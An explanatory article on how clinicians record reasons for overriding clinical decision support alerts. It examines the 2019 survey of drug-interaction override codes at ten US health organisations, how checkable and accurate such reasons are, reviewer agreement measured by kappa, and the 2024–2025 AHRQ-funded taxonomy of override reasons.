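# Recording why a human overrode an algorithm's recommendation: reason codes and written justifications in clinical decision support

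## What an override reason is and what it can show

An override reason is the explanation a clinician records for going against the advice of clinical decision support software. This software compares what the clinician is about to do with the patient's electronic record and, when one of its rules matches, shows a warning or recommendation called an alert. The clinician overrides the alert by proceeding despite the warning or declining the recommendation. Many systems then prompt the clinician for a reason, which they either pick from a fixed list (a picklist) or type in their own words (free text). The system stores a picklist choice as a category called a reason code.

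*Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) surveyed ten US health organisations, where clinicians overrode 91% of the drug-interaction alerts they saw in 2016 and recorded about two million reasons. It is not obvious what such a reason is evidence of. A doctor may have picked the one that actually motivated her, one that would justify the order to a reader, or the one nearest the cursor. Most of the careful checks on recorded reasons date from 2007 to 2020 and concern drug alerts that run on fixed rules.

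### One override, step by step

Suppose a doctor wants to prescribe the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for an infection, and the patient already takes warfarin, a drug that slows clotting. The antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect, which raises the risk of bleeding. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined this interaction, among others, at primary care practices in Boston. Its description of the record system there, as it worked between 2009 and 2011, shows what the doctor would have seen on the screen.

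When she entered the order, the system checked the new drug against the patient's active medications, using about 5,000 interaction rules, and found a match. The hospital network had graded each interaction by severity. A life-threatening one (level 1) would have blocked the order unless she stopped the interacting drug, and a minor one (level 3) would have produced a notice without interrupting her. Warfarin with this antibiotic was graded level 2, for interactions likely to cause serious injury, so she could either cancel the order or override the alert. To override it, she had to select one of five reasons: she would monitor the patient, she would change the dose in line with the alert, the patient had already taken the two drugs together without trouble, there was no reasonable alternative, or "Other", which came with a box for typed details. She could also order a follow-up laboratory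 test at that point, before the drug order went through.

The doctor chose the antibiotic before any alert appeared, perhaps with the interaction already in mind. The system asks her for a reason after that choice but before the order is final. The request can still change the outcome, because a doctor who finds no entry she can honestly select may cancel the order. But it can also come too late to capture any thinking, and the entry she selects need not have played any part in her decision. It may be a post-hoc rationalisation, a reason that someone gives after a choice, often without realising that it did not produce the choice. Or it may not reflect a reason at all, as Wright and colleagues caution that users who face an overlong list may pick at random, or take the top item, just to get on with the order.

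### Four purposes for one box

Wright and colleagues found little written on why hospitals collect override reasons, but they name four common purposes. The first is to document, at the time of ordering, that the prescriber knew of the danger and had grounds for going ahead, which may matter if the patient is harmed or someone alleges malpractice. The second is to inform the pharmacist, who may then not need to call the prescriber to verify the order. Third, hospitals hope to put pressure on prescribers, who might reconsider an override if they have to justify it. The fourth is to improve alerts, using the reasons to see which ones prescribers reject and why.

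A single box serves all four purposes badly because each favours a different design. The best proof of awareness is an entry specific to the patient, noting for example that the doctor knew about the warfarin, that the infection had resisted other drugs and that a blood test was due on Thursday. The pharmacist could use much of the same detail but needs it straight away, so passing the reason on matters more here than storing it well. Systems rarely send override reasons to pharmacies outside the hospital, as Wright and colleagues point out, and an outpatient prescriber's careful explanation may go unread.

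The people who maintain the alerts, by contrast, need candid answers from a short list of categories that they can count across thousands of overrides. One organisation in the 2019 survey offered the code "This alert is NOT useful". If prescribers chose that code a thousand times for one drug pair, it would strongly suggest that the alert should be retired. But choosing it even once would look careless in the file of a patient who later bled. A prescriber who expects a lawyer to read the entry therefore has a motive to choose something safer, such as "will monitor", and the maintenance team then loses the information it wanted.

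If the purpose is to put pressure on the prescriber, overriding the alert has to take some effort. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, for instance, ran a randomised trial with 1,963 clinicians of an alert that required a response from anyone ordering warfarin together with a common class of anti-inflammatory painkillers. They intended this to be a stronger intervention than an ordinary alert. But the added effort works against the other three purposes. Wright and colleagues cite earlier work in which users who had to type a reason often entered a space or random characters to get past the screen. Wright and colleagues had no outcome data to show which reasons, if any, help with the goals they list.

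### Three things called "the reason"

Even a sincere entry is ambiguous, because "the reason" for an act can mean at least three things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016, revised 2024) distinguishes them. A *normative* reason counts in favour of an act and helps to justify it. A *motivating* reason is the consideration on which the person acted. An *explanatory* reason explains why the act happened, whether or not it favoured the act or figured in the person's thinking.

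The entry's main example is Othello, who kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity is his motivating reason. The fact that he believes Iago's lies about her explains why he kills her. There is no normative reason for the killing, since Desdemona is faithful and infidelity would not justify murder anyway. In a second example, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. There is a normative reason for the tax, because it will reduce obesity in children, but that reason does not motivate the minister. She is corrupt and introduces the tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

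All three kinds of reason can apply to a single override. Suppose the warfarin alert is the doctor's twelfth that morning, and she dismisses it faster than she would have dismissed the first. The earlier alerts then help explain the override. Her own reason for going ahead is that the patient took the same two drugs together last year without trouble. Two other facts would justify the order, namely that no safer drug would treat the infection and that the clinic will test the patient's blood within days. The database entry is a separate statement that may match any of these reasons or none.

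A stated reason can also be true without being the one the doctor acted on. A person can believe she has two reasons for doing something and act on only one of them. The philosopher Donald Davidson used this possibility in 1963 to argue that the reasons people act on are causes of what they do. Our doctor may believe both that the patient tolerated the combination and that no reasonable alternative exists, so she could sincerely choose either code. A reviewer with the full chart could establish whether both beliefs were true and whether they justified the order, but still not know which one she acted on.

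### Facts, promises and judgements

The type of override reason determines what a reviewer can check. The codes that Wright and colleagues collected fall roughly into claims of fact ("Patient tolerated before", "Error in data", "Spoke with Transplant Service"), promises ("Will monitor", "Order this agent, will stop other drug") and judgements ("Benefit outweighs risk", "This is not clinically significant").

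To check a claim of fact, the reviewer looks at what was already true when the doctor overrode the alert. For "Patient has already tolerated combination", Slight and colleagues required that five half-lives of the more recently started drug had passed. A half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of the drug present. After five half-lives, a regularly taken drug has reached about 97% of its steady level, so the patient has had close to the full exposure. This is a sensible test of whether the patient had taken the drugs together for long enough, but it does not show whether the patient felt well on them. Charts also have gaps. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) reviewed overrides of kidney-related drug alerts in the same Boston network and sometimes had difficulty finding evidence for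 the recorded reason. A missing record of past treatment is weak evidence that the treatment never happened, particularly if another clinic prescribed it.

When a doctor overrides an alert by promising to order a test, a reviewer can't check the promise right away and has to set a deadline. Slight and colleagues allowed three days for a test after an alert about methotrexate, a week for tacrolimus, three weeks for the clotting test that warfarin calls for and twelve weeks for lithium. A doctor who misses the deadline may well have meant to order the test and forgotten. In the systems that Wright and colleagues examined, choosing such a code only logged the intention, and the doctor had to order the test separately.

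Promises are still common in newer picklists. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) describes a blood-pressure alert for patients with chronic kidney disease whose override list consisted of four promises and "other". Clinicians chose a promise in 661 of 742 overrides. Some promises are easier to check than others. "Will repeat the blood pressure measurement" should lead to a new reading in the chart, but the conversation promised by "will discuss with patient", which clinicians chose 179 times, is recorded only if somebody writes it down.

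Judgements are the hardest reasons to check, since no single chart entry confirms that a benefit outweighs a risk. The reviewer has to weigh the two again using the patient's condition and the published evidence, and two competent reviewers may disagree. Researchers sometimes substitute an easier test. For "No reasonable alternatives", Slight and colleagues accepted evidence that no drug of the same class was safer, but they also accepted appropriate monitoring or a dose adjustment. Monitoring makes a risky combination safer, but it isn't evidence of whether an alternative existed.

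Some codes are hard to classify. "Have adjusted or will adjust dose" could mean that the doctor has already changed the dose or intends to, and the reviewer cannot tell which. "Interaction noted" means only that the doctor noticed the interaction, and charts don't record what a doctor notices.

### What researchers measure

Studies of override reasons use several measures that are easy to confuse. *Completion* is the share of overrides for which the clinician entered any reason. It is easy to count, but it is almost no evidence that the reasons are informative. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) reports that clinicians in two Saudi hospitals selected no reason for 37.7% of overrides. The most common choice, at 43.3%, was "physician approved override", which adds almost no information beyond the fact of the override. Of 13,461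 typed entries, 68% were nonsense such as "CCCC".

*Accuracy* is whether the stated reason is true of the patient or the alert. *Follow-through* is whether anyone carried out the action the clinician promised. *Impact of an electronic antibiotic time-out best practice alert on antibiotic use* (2025) studied an alert that prompted hospital prescribers to reconsider a patient's antibiotics. Prescribers followed through on their selected option 56% of the time. They had the alert open for a median of five seconds.

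*Appropriateness* is whether reviewers judge the override clinically right, whatever reason the clinician recorded. An override can be judged appropriate even if the clinician doesn't do what the recorded reason promised. Slight and colleagues judged 121 overrides appropriate in which the doctor had promised to monitor, and the monitoring took place in 43. Some studies do consider the recorded reason when judging appropriateness. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and described a common procedure in which an override counted as appropriate if the physician's stated reason met the study's criteria and held up when checked against charts and guidelines. Under that procedure, a sound decision can be judged inappropriate because the physician chose the code carelessly. Ray, Wilson and colleagues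 (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only 3 of 22 systematic reviews of alerts gave a rate of appropriate or inappropriate overrides, while 10 gave an override rate.

Since appropriateness rests on human judgement, researchers usually have two people rate the same cases and report how well they agree. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa:

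κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of cases on which the raters agreed, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would have agreed by chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through an example in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. They agree that 6 are abnormal and 11 are normal, and they disagree on the other 3, so pₒ is 17/20, or 0.85. One obstetrician calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%. If each had assigned labels at random at those rates, they would have agreed on "abnormal" in 0.30 × 0.45 of cases and on "normal" in 0.70 × 0.55, so pₑ is 0.52. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

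Override studies report high kappa values. Slight and colleagues reported 0.84, from a second reading of 80 of their 338 charts, and the values Poly and colleagues collected range from 0.79 to 0.97. But a high kappa means only that the raters applied their criteria the same way. In the studies Poly and colleagues collected, the share of drug-interaction overrides that reviewers called appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. Some of that spread must come from differences between alerts and patients, and much of the rest probably comes from differences between the criteria.

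### True reasons for bad overrides, and the reverse

An override can have a recorded reason and still be inappropriate. In the kidney alerts that Cho and colleagues reviewed, the most common reason code was "patient has tolerated this drug in the past". Physicians and nurse practitioners gave it for 180 of the overrides reviewed, and the reviewers judged only 58 of those appropriate.

It is easy to see how a true reason could end up among the other 122. Take a patient who has used metformin, a diabetes drug that the kidneys clear, for six years without trouble. Over the past six months the patient's kidney function has fallen steadily and is now well below the level at which the alert appears. The doctor renews the prescription and selects "has tolerated this drug in the past". The statement is accurate, but the patient tolerated the drug with healthier kidneys, and the decline since then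 is exactly what the alert is about. (Not all 122 need fit this pattern, given how hard evidence of past tolerance sometimes was to find.)

The opposite case appeared under the code "new evidence supports therapy of this type". Reviewers judged 8 of 20 such overrides appropriate because the patient's kidney function was near the threshold, or because the physician had tried a substitute first or had started at the lowest dose, not because of new evidence. If one of those physicians knew of no new evidence and clicked the code to get past the screen, the recorded reason was false even though the prescription was appropriate. An auditor who read only the codes might well question that prescription and accept the one for metformin.

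## Ten US health organisations and their 177 override reasons

A clinician who answers an alert from a picklist can record only the reasons listed, and these lists differ greatly between organisations. In *Drug-Drug Interaction Override reasons*, a forum post on how the 2019 survey began, Dean Sittig recalled that he and his co-authors had noticed during an earlier project that no two organisations offered the same set of reasons. Two colleagues elsewhere then asked them for the "best set", and they started a new study to find one.

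Wright and colleagues invited organisations that had used an electronic record throughout 2016, showed drug-interaction alerts and let users pick a coded reason for overriding them. The ten that took part included a children's hospital in Philadelphia and a Kaiser Permanente region in Oregon. Their record systems came from three vendors (Epic, Cerner and Allscripts). Each organisation searched its own database and reported how many alerts its users saw, how many they overrode and how often they chose each code. The researchers did not collect typed reasons, partly because their earlier work had found that these often contained confidential patient information and sometimes passwords.

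Several organisations would share only anonymous totals, so the paper identifies each site by a number. These totals can't show which drugs set off an alert, or whether one doctor chose the same reason many times in a day.

Users at Wright and colleagues' ten sites overrode 2.8 million of the 3.1 million alerts shown in the year (91%), and gave a coded reason for 2.0 million of those overrides. The override rate is on the high side. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled studies of interaction alerts and found a rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

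### Sorting the codes

To compare ten different lists, the researchers used card sorting. In this method each item goes on its own card. The sorters put cards with similar meanings in the same pile, name the piles, and then go through them again, splitting and merging until the piles settle. The categories come from the items themselves, so nobody has to fix them in advance. Where a code was unclear, the researchers asked the site that used it. They also judged whether each code could apply to a drug-interaction alert at all. They ended up with twelve categories:

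| Category | Example from a picklist | Times chosen | Share of recorded reasons | List entries | Sites offering it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor or take precautions | "Will monitor" | 795,990 | 39.6% | 7 | 5 |
| Not clinically significant | "Inaccurate warning" | 411,782 | 20.5% | 22 | 9 |
| Benefit outweighs risk | "No good alternative" | 365,734 | 18.2% | 14 | 9 |
| Patient tolerated previously | "Current therapy" | 117,923 | 5.9% | 5 | 5 |
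| Dose adjusted | "Adjusted dose" | 101,593 | 5.1% | 4 | 3 |
| Not related to drug interactions | "Patient is NOT pregnant" | 84,911 | 4.2% | 89 | 7 |
| Not the recipient's responsibility | "Defer to pharmacist" | 52,886 | 2.6% | 9 | 4 |
| Not ordering a medication | "Entering an historical medication" | 51,570 | 2.6% | 6 | 2 |
| Agreement, though overridden | "Order this agent, will stop other drug" | 11,969 | 0.6% | 4 | 3 |
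| See comments | "Other (free text)" | 8,387 | 0.4% | 4 | 3 |
| Order is urgent | "Emergency" | 5,220 | 0.3% | 11 | 4 |
| Error in data | "Data error" | 2,841 | 0.1% | 2 | 2 |

The figure of 177 is the combined length of the ten lists, although the paper calls the reasons unique. It counts "Benefit outweighs risk" three times because three sites used those words. Removing exact repeats leaves about 160 wordings, some of which differ only trivially, such as "Benefit outweighs risk" and "Benefits outweigh risks".

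Another team might have grouped some of the reasons differently. The researchers put "Medically indicated for diagnosis" under "not clinically significant", although a doctor who picks it may accept that the interaction is dangerous but think the drug is worth the risk. They put "Essential therapy, will take precautions" under monitoring, although "essential therapy" is a claim about benefit. They report no kappa for the grouping, so we can't tell how closely a second team would have agreed with them.

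### Three options or a hundred

The sites differed even more in the length of their lists and in how often anyone used them.

| Site | Overrides | Overrides with a coded reason | Options on the list | Share of all recorded reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 495,350 | 44% | 7 | 11.0% |
| 2 | 122,455 | 12% | 100 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 24,089 | 17% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 56,532 | 18% | 6 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 96,775 | 27% | 6 | 1.3% |
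| 6 | 1,335,764 | 100% (required) | 16 | 66.4% |
| 7 | 273,203 | 8% | 3 | 1.1% |
| 8 | 141,827 | 81% | 9 | 5.7% |
| 9 | 186,180 | 100% (required) | 21 | 9.3% |
| 10 | 93,610 | 82% | 3 | 3.8% |

Users gave a coded reason for 71% of overrides overall, but most of those reasons came from the two sites that required one. At the eight sites where it was optional, users gave a reason for 37% of overrides. List length doesn't explain the spread among those eight, since the lowest completion rate (8%) and the highest (82%) both came from lists of three options. Screen layout may have mattered more, but Wright and colleagues had no data on how many reasons users could see at once or whether they had to scroll.

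Users at the two sites that required a reason overrode 93% and 90% of alerts, compared with 90% at the other eight sites combined. There is no sign here that having to give a reason made prescribers reconsider, but the sites differed in too many other ways for this to be a strong test.

No category appeared on all ten lists. At five of the sites, a doctor who planned to order a blood test could select that plan as the override reason. At the other five, the doctor had to choose a different reason, type a comment if the system allowed it, or leave the reason blank.

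Wright and colleagues attribute the variation to the lack of a national standard, which leaves each organisation and vendor to write its own list. Some software lets individual users write their own lists too. NextGen's *Create a List of Drug Interaction Override Reasons*, a page from the record-system vendor's manual, explains how to add a new reason, which goes to the top of the list unless the user moves it. If hurried users tend to pick the top item, as Wright and colleagues suspect, the newest reason could become the most popular simply because it is listed first.

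### Reasons that could not apply

Half of the override reasons (89 of 177) were unrelated to drug interactions. For example, "Patient does not have stated allergy" applies to an allergy alert, "Clearance wrong due to wrong ht/length" applies to a warning about kidney function, and "Insurance information incorrect" has little to do with prescribing. Many sites reported using a single list for every kind of medication alert. Some had software that could not show different lists for different alerts, and others had never set it up to do so.

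These stray entries make it possible to test the accuracy of the reasons without reading patients' charts. Every alert in the survey concerned a drug interaction. It may be true that a patient isn't pregnant, but that can't explain why such an alert did not apply. Users chose irrelevant codes like this 84,911 times, or in 4.2% of recorded reasons.

At least 70,000 irrelevant choices came from sites with 21 options or fewer. The site with 100 options could have contributed at most 14,718, the total number of reasons its users recorded that year.

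The true share of careless choices is probably well above 4.2%, because a careless click can be detected only when it lands on an irrelevant entry. A doctor who always clicks the first item and finds "Will monitor" there will never be detected. At the three sites with no irrelevant codes on their lists, no careless click could be detected. If careless users clicked at random and a quarter of the entries were irrelevant, only one careless click in four would be detected, and a 4.2% rate of irrelevant reasons would imply that about 17% of all choices were careless. The real proportions are unknown, so the 17% is only an illustration.

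The researchers may have wrongly classed a few of the 84,911 as irrelevant. For example, they classed "Will cancel the NSAID" as irrelevant, but it would be a sensible reply to an alert about warfarin and an NSAID (an anti-inflammatory painkiller). They published no counts for individual codes, so readers cannot exclude such cases. I don't expect these cases to affect the overall result much, because many of the 89 entries concern allergies, blood transfusions and other unrelated matters.

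Such mismatches still occur, and in the other direction too. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio found in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) that the most common reason for overriding *allergy* alerts in 2023 at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, one of the ten organisations, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions".

### One site behind the 78%

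Three categories ("will monitor or take precautions", "not clinically significant" and "benefit outweighs risk") accounted for 78% of the overrides that had a coded reason and 56% of all 2.8 million overrides. The paper's headline result incorrectly gives 78% as the share of all overrides.

A bigger problem with generalising the 78% to American prescribers is that two thirds of all the recorded reasons came from Site 6, which had by far the most alerts and required a reason for every override. The pooled figures therefore largely reflect that site's 16-option list and its users' habits.

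Site 6 must have offered a monitoring code, because users across the ten sites chose that category 795,990 times and the other nine sites recorded only 675,042 reasons of any kind. At least 67% of site 6's reasons must also have fallen into the top three categories. With a lower share, the pooled total for those categories would be impossible, even if every reason at the other sites belonged to them. At the other nine sites combined, the three categories could have made up anywhere from 35% to 100% of reasons. Category counts for each site would give the exact share, but the paper reports only pooled counts.

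A hospital should therefore not expect 40% of its own override reasons to be promises to monitor, particularly if its list has no such code. But O'Sullivan and colleagues also found "Will monitor" among the most common reasons across the studies they reviewed, so its popularity is not limited to site 6. They thought such reasons gave little insight into alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts after seeing too many.

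The other two leading categories are more useful to the people who maintain the alerts. Wright and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that prescribers are often right when they call an interaction insignificant or say that the benefit outweighs the risk. They suggest using these overrides to find alerts that a hospital could switch off or narrow. They could not identify any such alerts in their own data, which lacked the names of the drugs.

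### Making the reason do something

Some users had to override an alert to follow its advice. In some systems, a doctor could cancel the new drug from the alert window but could not stop the old one. A doctor who agreed that the two drugs should not be combined but wanted to keep the new one had to override the alert, select "Order this agent, will stop other drug", and then remember to stop the old drug. The 11,969 overrides in the "agreement" category include cases like this, so it would be wrong to count every override as a rejection of the advice. Wright and colleagues recommend letting the user stop either drug from the alert itself.

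They recommend the same approach to monitoring. An *actionable* reason carries out the step it describes, or at least puts the order for it on the same screen. Some pairs of drugs prolong the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat visible on an electrocardiogram, and can cause a dangerous heart rhythm. An alert about such a pair would show the patient's latest QT measurement and let the doctor order a new electrocardiogram immediately. A warfarin alert would show the last clotting result and offer another test or, where the evidence supports it, a change of dose. If the right precautions were already in place, ideally no alert would appear. Only one of the ten sites had built anything like this, and only for a small number of interactions.

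An actionable reason would also be better evidence than a promise to monitor. Slight and colleagues found that prescribers in Boston often did not keep such promises. A test order placed from the alert is timestamped, and a reviewer can look for the result. The reviewer still couldn't tell whether the doctor had already planned the test or ordered it because the alert offered it.

Wright and colleagues were more worried about codes that pass the decision to somebody else. Some users chose "Defer to pharmacist" or "Defer to primary physician" for orders they had placed themselves and were often responsible for. The system did not necessarily tell the pharmacist or the physician, so each might assume the other had dealt with the risk. The researchers would require the prescriber to name the responsible person and get that person's approval for the order, before the pharmacy dispenses the drug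 if there is time.

They advise that the picklist offer a few accurate reasons, written for the specific interaction, that together cover every relevant category. It is hard to keep the list short and still cover every category, because eleven of the twelve are relevant to interactions. A list with one entry for each would be longer than the lists at seven of the ten sites. Tailoring helps shorten the list, since "dose adjusted" can be left out when no dose of the drug would be safe. But a list can also become too narrow. The blood-pressure alert in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* offered only promises and "other", and clinicians typed 98 comments. Common themes were that another doctor was responsible, that the patient could not tolerate the drug and that the clinician disagreed with the recommendation, none of which the listed promises covered.

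A fairly short list of reasons can also produce uninformative answers. The two Saudi hospitals in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* offered eleven options. The options clinicians chose most often were that a physician had approved the override and that a physician had reviewed the interaction, neither of which explains the decision.

Wright and colleagues did not test their advice by comparing an old list with a new one. They acknowledge that tailored alerts would take a lot of work, and suggest starting with a few high-risk interactions, such as the 7 drug pairs earlier researchers proposed for adults and the 19 for children. They also want the companies that sell drug databases to supply the alternatives and monitoring advice in a form software can use, so that each hospital need not write its own.

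Five years later, Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024) found that there was still no standard or widely adopted taxonomy of override reasons and that each system seemed to use its own terms. They reported this in *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, written for a US federal agency. Anyone who wants to compare override reasons from two hospitals must usually begin by sorting the codes by hand, as Wright and colleagues did.

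## A US federal taxonomy of override reasons

In 2024 a workgroup funded by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) proposed a common set of categories so that hospitals would not have to sort each other's codes from scratch. The categories, published in a report by Boxwala and colleagues, were meant to cover much more than the twelve that Wright and colleagues had drawn from drug-interaction alerts. They had to suit cancer-screening reminders as well as allergy warnings, and patients using an app at home as well as doctors. The workgroup calls whoever receives the advice the *recipient*. The report carries a notice that its opinions are not AHRQ's official position.

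### Building categories from existing lists

The team first collected override reasons already in use. A search of PubMed, an index of medical research, returned 76 articles. The team read 40 of them in full, plus 15 more found through those 40, and 30 of these 55 articles contained override reasons. Three health systems, two developers of decision-support tools and one record-system vendor also sent lists from their own software, which yielded 150 different reasons.

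The team drafted the taxonomy by grouping the reasons under broad headings from an existing framework for the life cycle of decision support, changing the headings where the reasons didn't fit. Eight team members then sorted the collected reasons into the draft categories to test whether they fit. Unlike the 2019 card sorting, this exercise started from existing categories. The team also interviewed four experts and revised the draft based on the sorting and the interviews.

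Patients were nearly absent from this material. All the articles on decision support concerned tools for clinicians, and the codes that mentioned patients were mostly variants of "Patient refused", which doesn't show whether the patient was afraid, unconvinced or short of money. The team therefore read seven articles on why patients don't follow medical advice and asked the interviewees for more ideas. Two of the resulting categories, one for technical problems and one for physical or psychological barriers, matched no entry in any real system the team had seen. The report's example of a technical problem is a patient who is asked to track her blood sugar but has a broken meter. Such cases surely occur, but nobody has measured how often patients would give this reason if an app offered it.

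### Six domains and 28 subdomains

The taxonomy has six domains, each divided into subdomains. The table shows the 2025 version, with the names shortened and with examples from systems in use.

| Domain | Subdomains | Examples from real systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advice does not apply to the patient | Not eligible; intended action is indicated or ordered; recommended action already done; recommended action failed before; intended action tolerated before; not relevant or not a priority now | "Received at outside facility", "Palliative care" |
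| 2. Advice came in a poor context | Too little time; wrong moment; wrong person; waiting for information | "I have not yet seen the patient" |
| 3. Recipient disputes the evidence | Evidence out of date; expert advised otherwise; local policy differs; recipient disagrees or does not trust the advice | "Physician objection to guidelines" |
| 4. Recipient is concerned about outcomes | Balance of risk and benefit; step taken to reduce the risk; advice likely to cause harm; contraindication | "No reasonable alternatives", "Will monitor" |
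| 5. Advice conflicts with the patient's preferences or values | Fear of discomfort; no wish or need to change; cultural or religious reason; prefers an alternative | "Views test with distaste/disgust" |
| 6. Advice is not convenient or feasible | No caregiver or social support; not available; technical problems; cost; recipient does not understand it or know how; illness or disability | "Ride not available (specify family or ambulance)" |

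Some subdomains refer to a *recommended* action and others to an *intended* one, because decision support gives two kinds of advice. A reminder may recommend a colonoscopy that the doctor had not planned, and she can decline because the patient had one last year at another hospital. A drug alert warns about a drug the doctor already intends to prescribe, and she can prescribe it anyway because the patient has tolerated it before. The taxonomy covers both kinds, so no single alert needs all 28 subdomains.

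The domains roughly separate overrides by what would have to change to prevent them. If most overrides of a reminder fall in domain 1, its rule probably selects the wrong patients. If most fall in domain 2, the rule may be sound, but the reminder appears too early in the visit or goes to the wrong person. Many overrides in domain 6 would suggest that patients need help that no software change can provide, such as cheaper drugs or a ride to the clinic.

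The categories record only the reason the recipient gave, and Boxwala and colleagues explicitly leave the underlying fault in the software or its data for a separate investigation. As a result, the taxonomy groups some reasons that need different repairs. The first subdomain includes both "Patient not eligible", which may need a narrower rule, and "Clinical info/calculation incorrect", which may need a corrected record.

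The subdomains also merge specific reasons on purpose. "Contraindication: Hyperkalemia" (too much potassium in the blood) and "Contraindication: Brain injury/edema" both become "patient has contraindication". A list with a category for every medical condition would be too long to maintain, and most categories would hold too few overrides to compare.

### From category to button

Category names that suit analysts make poor button labels. A doctor in a hurry would rather see "GI bleeding" (bleeding in the gut) than the long, abstract "Patient has contraindication to recommended action". Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote sample wording for each subdomain in *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*. Four informants reviewed the drafts and asked for wording that was specific to the alert, short, unambiguous and suited to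 its reader.

The last requirement matters more now that many patients can read their own records. Wording meant for a doctor may reach the patient it describes, and the informants wanted it to be respectful and free of judgement. Several entries changed considerably between the first draft and the final version:

| Subdomain | First draft | Final wording |
|---|---|---|
| Intended action tolerated before | "Side effect not seen in prior treatment" | "Previously tolerated" |
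| Wrong person | "Wrong recipient" | "Not my role", or a named specialty's responsibility |
| Wrong moment | "Not right time to address" | "Remind me in ____", "Inconvenient currently" |
| Fear of discomfort | "Patient fears discomfort" | "Patient anticipates discomfort", "Patient concerned about ____" |
| No wish or need to change | "Patient feels it is unnecessary" | "Patient opted out", "Patient prefers current plan", "Patient decided no change" |

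Most of these are improvements, but the polite wording in the last row loses information. "Patient feels it is unnecessary" gave a reason for declining, while "Patient opted out" records only that the patient declined, much like the "Patient refused" codes that the workgroup had criticised a year earlier. "Remind me in two days" is also more an instruction to the software than a reason, since the doctor may want the delay because she is busy, is waiting for a result or wants the message to go away.

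If an entry has a blank, the developer fills it in before the alert goes live. For an alert that recommends a blood thinner, the developer might offer "Contraindication: GI bleeding" and "Contraindication: recent surgery" as separate buttons. This saves the clinician from typing, but someone has to predict the likely reasons for each alert.

The new wording can also make a reason easier to check. In 2024 the workgroup placed "Will monitor" in the subdomain for steps that reduce a risk, which covered both planned and completed steps. The sample wording from 2025 is "Ordered ____" or "Followup scheduled". With either one, the doctor claims to have already done something, so a reviewer can look for the order or the appointment. But hospitals can keep "Will monitor" and assign it to the same subdomain, so data pooled from two hospitals could count a planned step and a completed order as the same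 reason.

Better wording won't help much if clinicians don't read it. A few informants suspected that people choose more carefully when they believe somebody will use the answers, and otherwise take the first option. The workgroup advises developers to consider not asking for a reason when they have no good use for it.

### Reasons that fit in more than one place

In 2025 Boxwala and colleagues described the subdomains as mutually exclusive, meaning that no reason belongs in more than one, but some ordinary cases are hard to fit into only one.

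A patient who declines an expensive new drug after her doctor describes its side effects may object to both the price and the side effects. That alone is no problem for the taxonomy, because an analyst would record both reasons, each in its own category.

Her worry about side effects is harder to place, because it fits in several categories. Under patient preferences, the sample entry "Patient concerned about ____" gives side effects as one way to fill the blank. Health outcomes includes "Risk of ____", with liver toxicity as the example, and "Risks outweigh benefits". The 2024 report also placed a real code, "Potential side effects", under health outcomes. The workgroup deliberately allowed any recipient to use any domain, so a patient who gets the recommendation on her phone can record a concern about health outcomes. An analyst who put patients' worries under preferences and clinicians'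 worries under outcomes would be adding a restriction that the workgroup chose not to make.

In a second case, a doctor skips a flu vaccination reminder because the patient has chest pain and the appointment lasts fifteen minutes. The reason could be coded as "Not a priority in this visit", which belongs to domain 1, or "Not enough time", which belongs to domain 2. The 2024 report's example of too little time is a visit in which more pressing health needs leave no time for a vaccination. If the hospital's analyst picks domain 1, the data suggest that the reminder should not have appeared for this patient, while domain 2 suggests that it should appear again at the next visit.

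The workgroup put contraindications in domain 1 ("does not apply") in 2024 and moved them to domain 4 ("concerned about outcomes") in 2025. Either placement is defensible, because a drug that a patient is allergic to is unsuitable for her and would also harm her. But a hospital that reported its overrides by domain would see a shift from domain 1 to domain 4 even if its doctors did nothing differently.

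Written rules could settle many of these cases. One rule might be to code any refusal by the patient under domain 5, even if the patient's reason is medical. The 2024 report defines each subdomain and gives examples, but it has few rules for choosing between two subdomains that both fit.

### What "validated" meant

The 2025 report also calls the subdomains validated and comprehensive. The validation, done in 2024, consisted of interviews with six people (among them clinicians, researchers and patient representatives), two further lists of reasons from health systems, and a final exercise in which the team sorted typed override comments from another study. When team members chose different codes for the same comment, they discussed the difference and refined the wording. In the same report, Boxwala and colleagues acknowledge that the taxonomy "did not undergo a formal validation process".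 The interviews for the 2025 report concerned the on-screen wording and the technical standards, so they were not a formal validation of the taxonomy either.

These checks are reasonable evidence that the taxonomy has few large gaps, at least for clinicians, but much weaker evidence that two people would use it the same way. The team clearly saw some disagreement in the final exercise but reported neither how often coders disagreed nor a kappa. It could also have measured agreement in the earlier card sort, when eight people were available to sort the same reasons.

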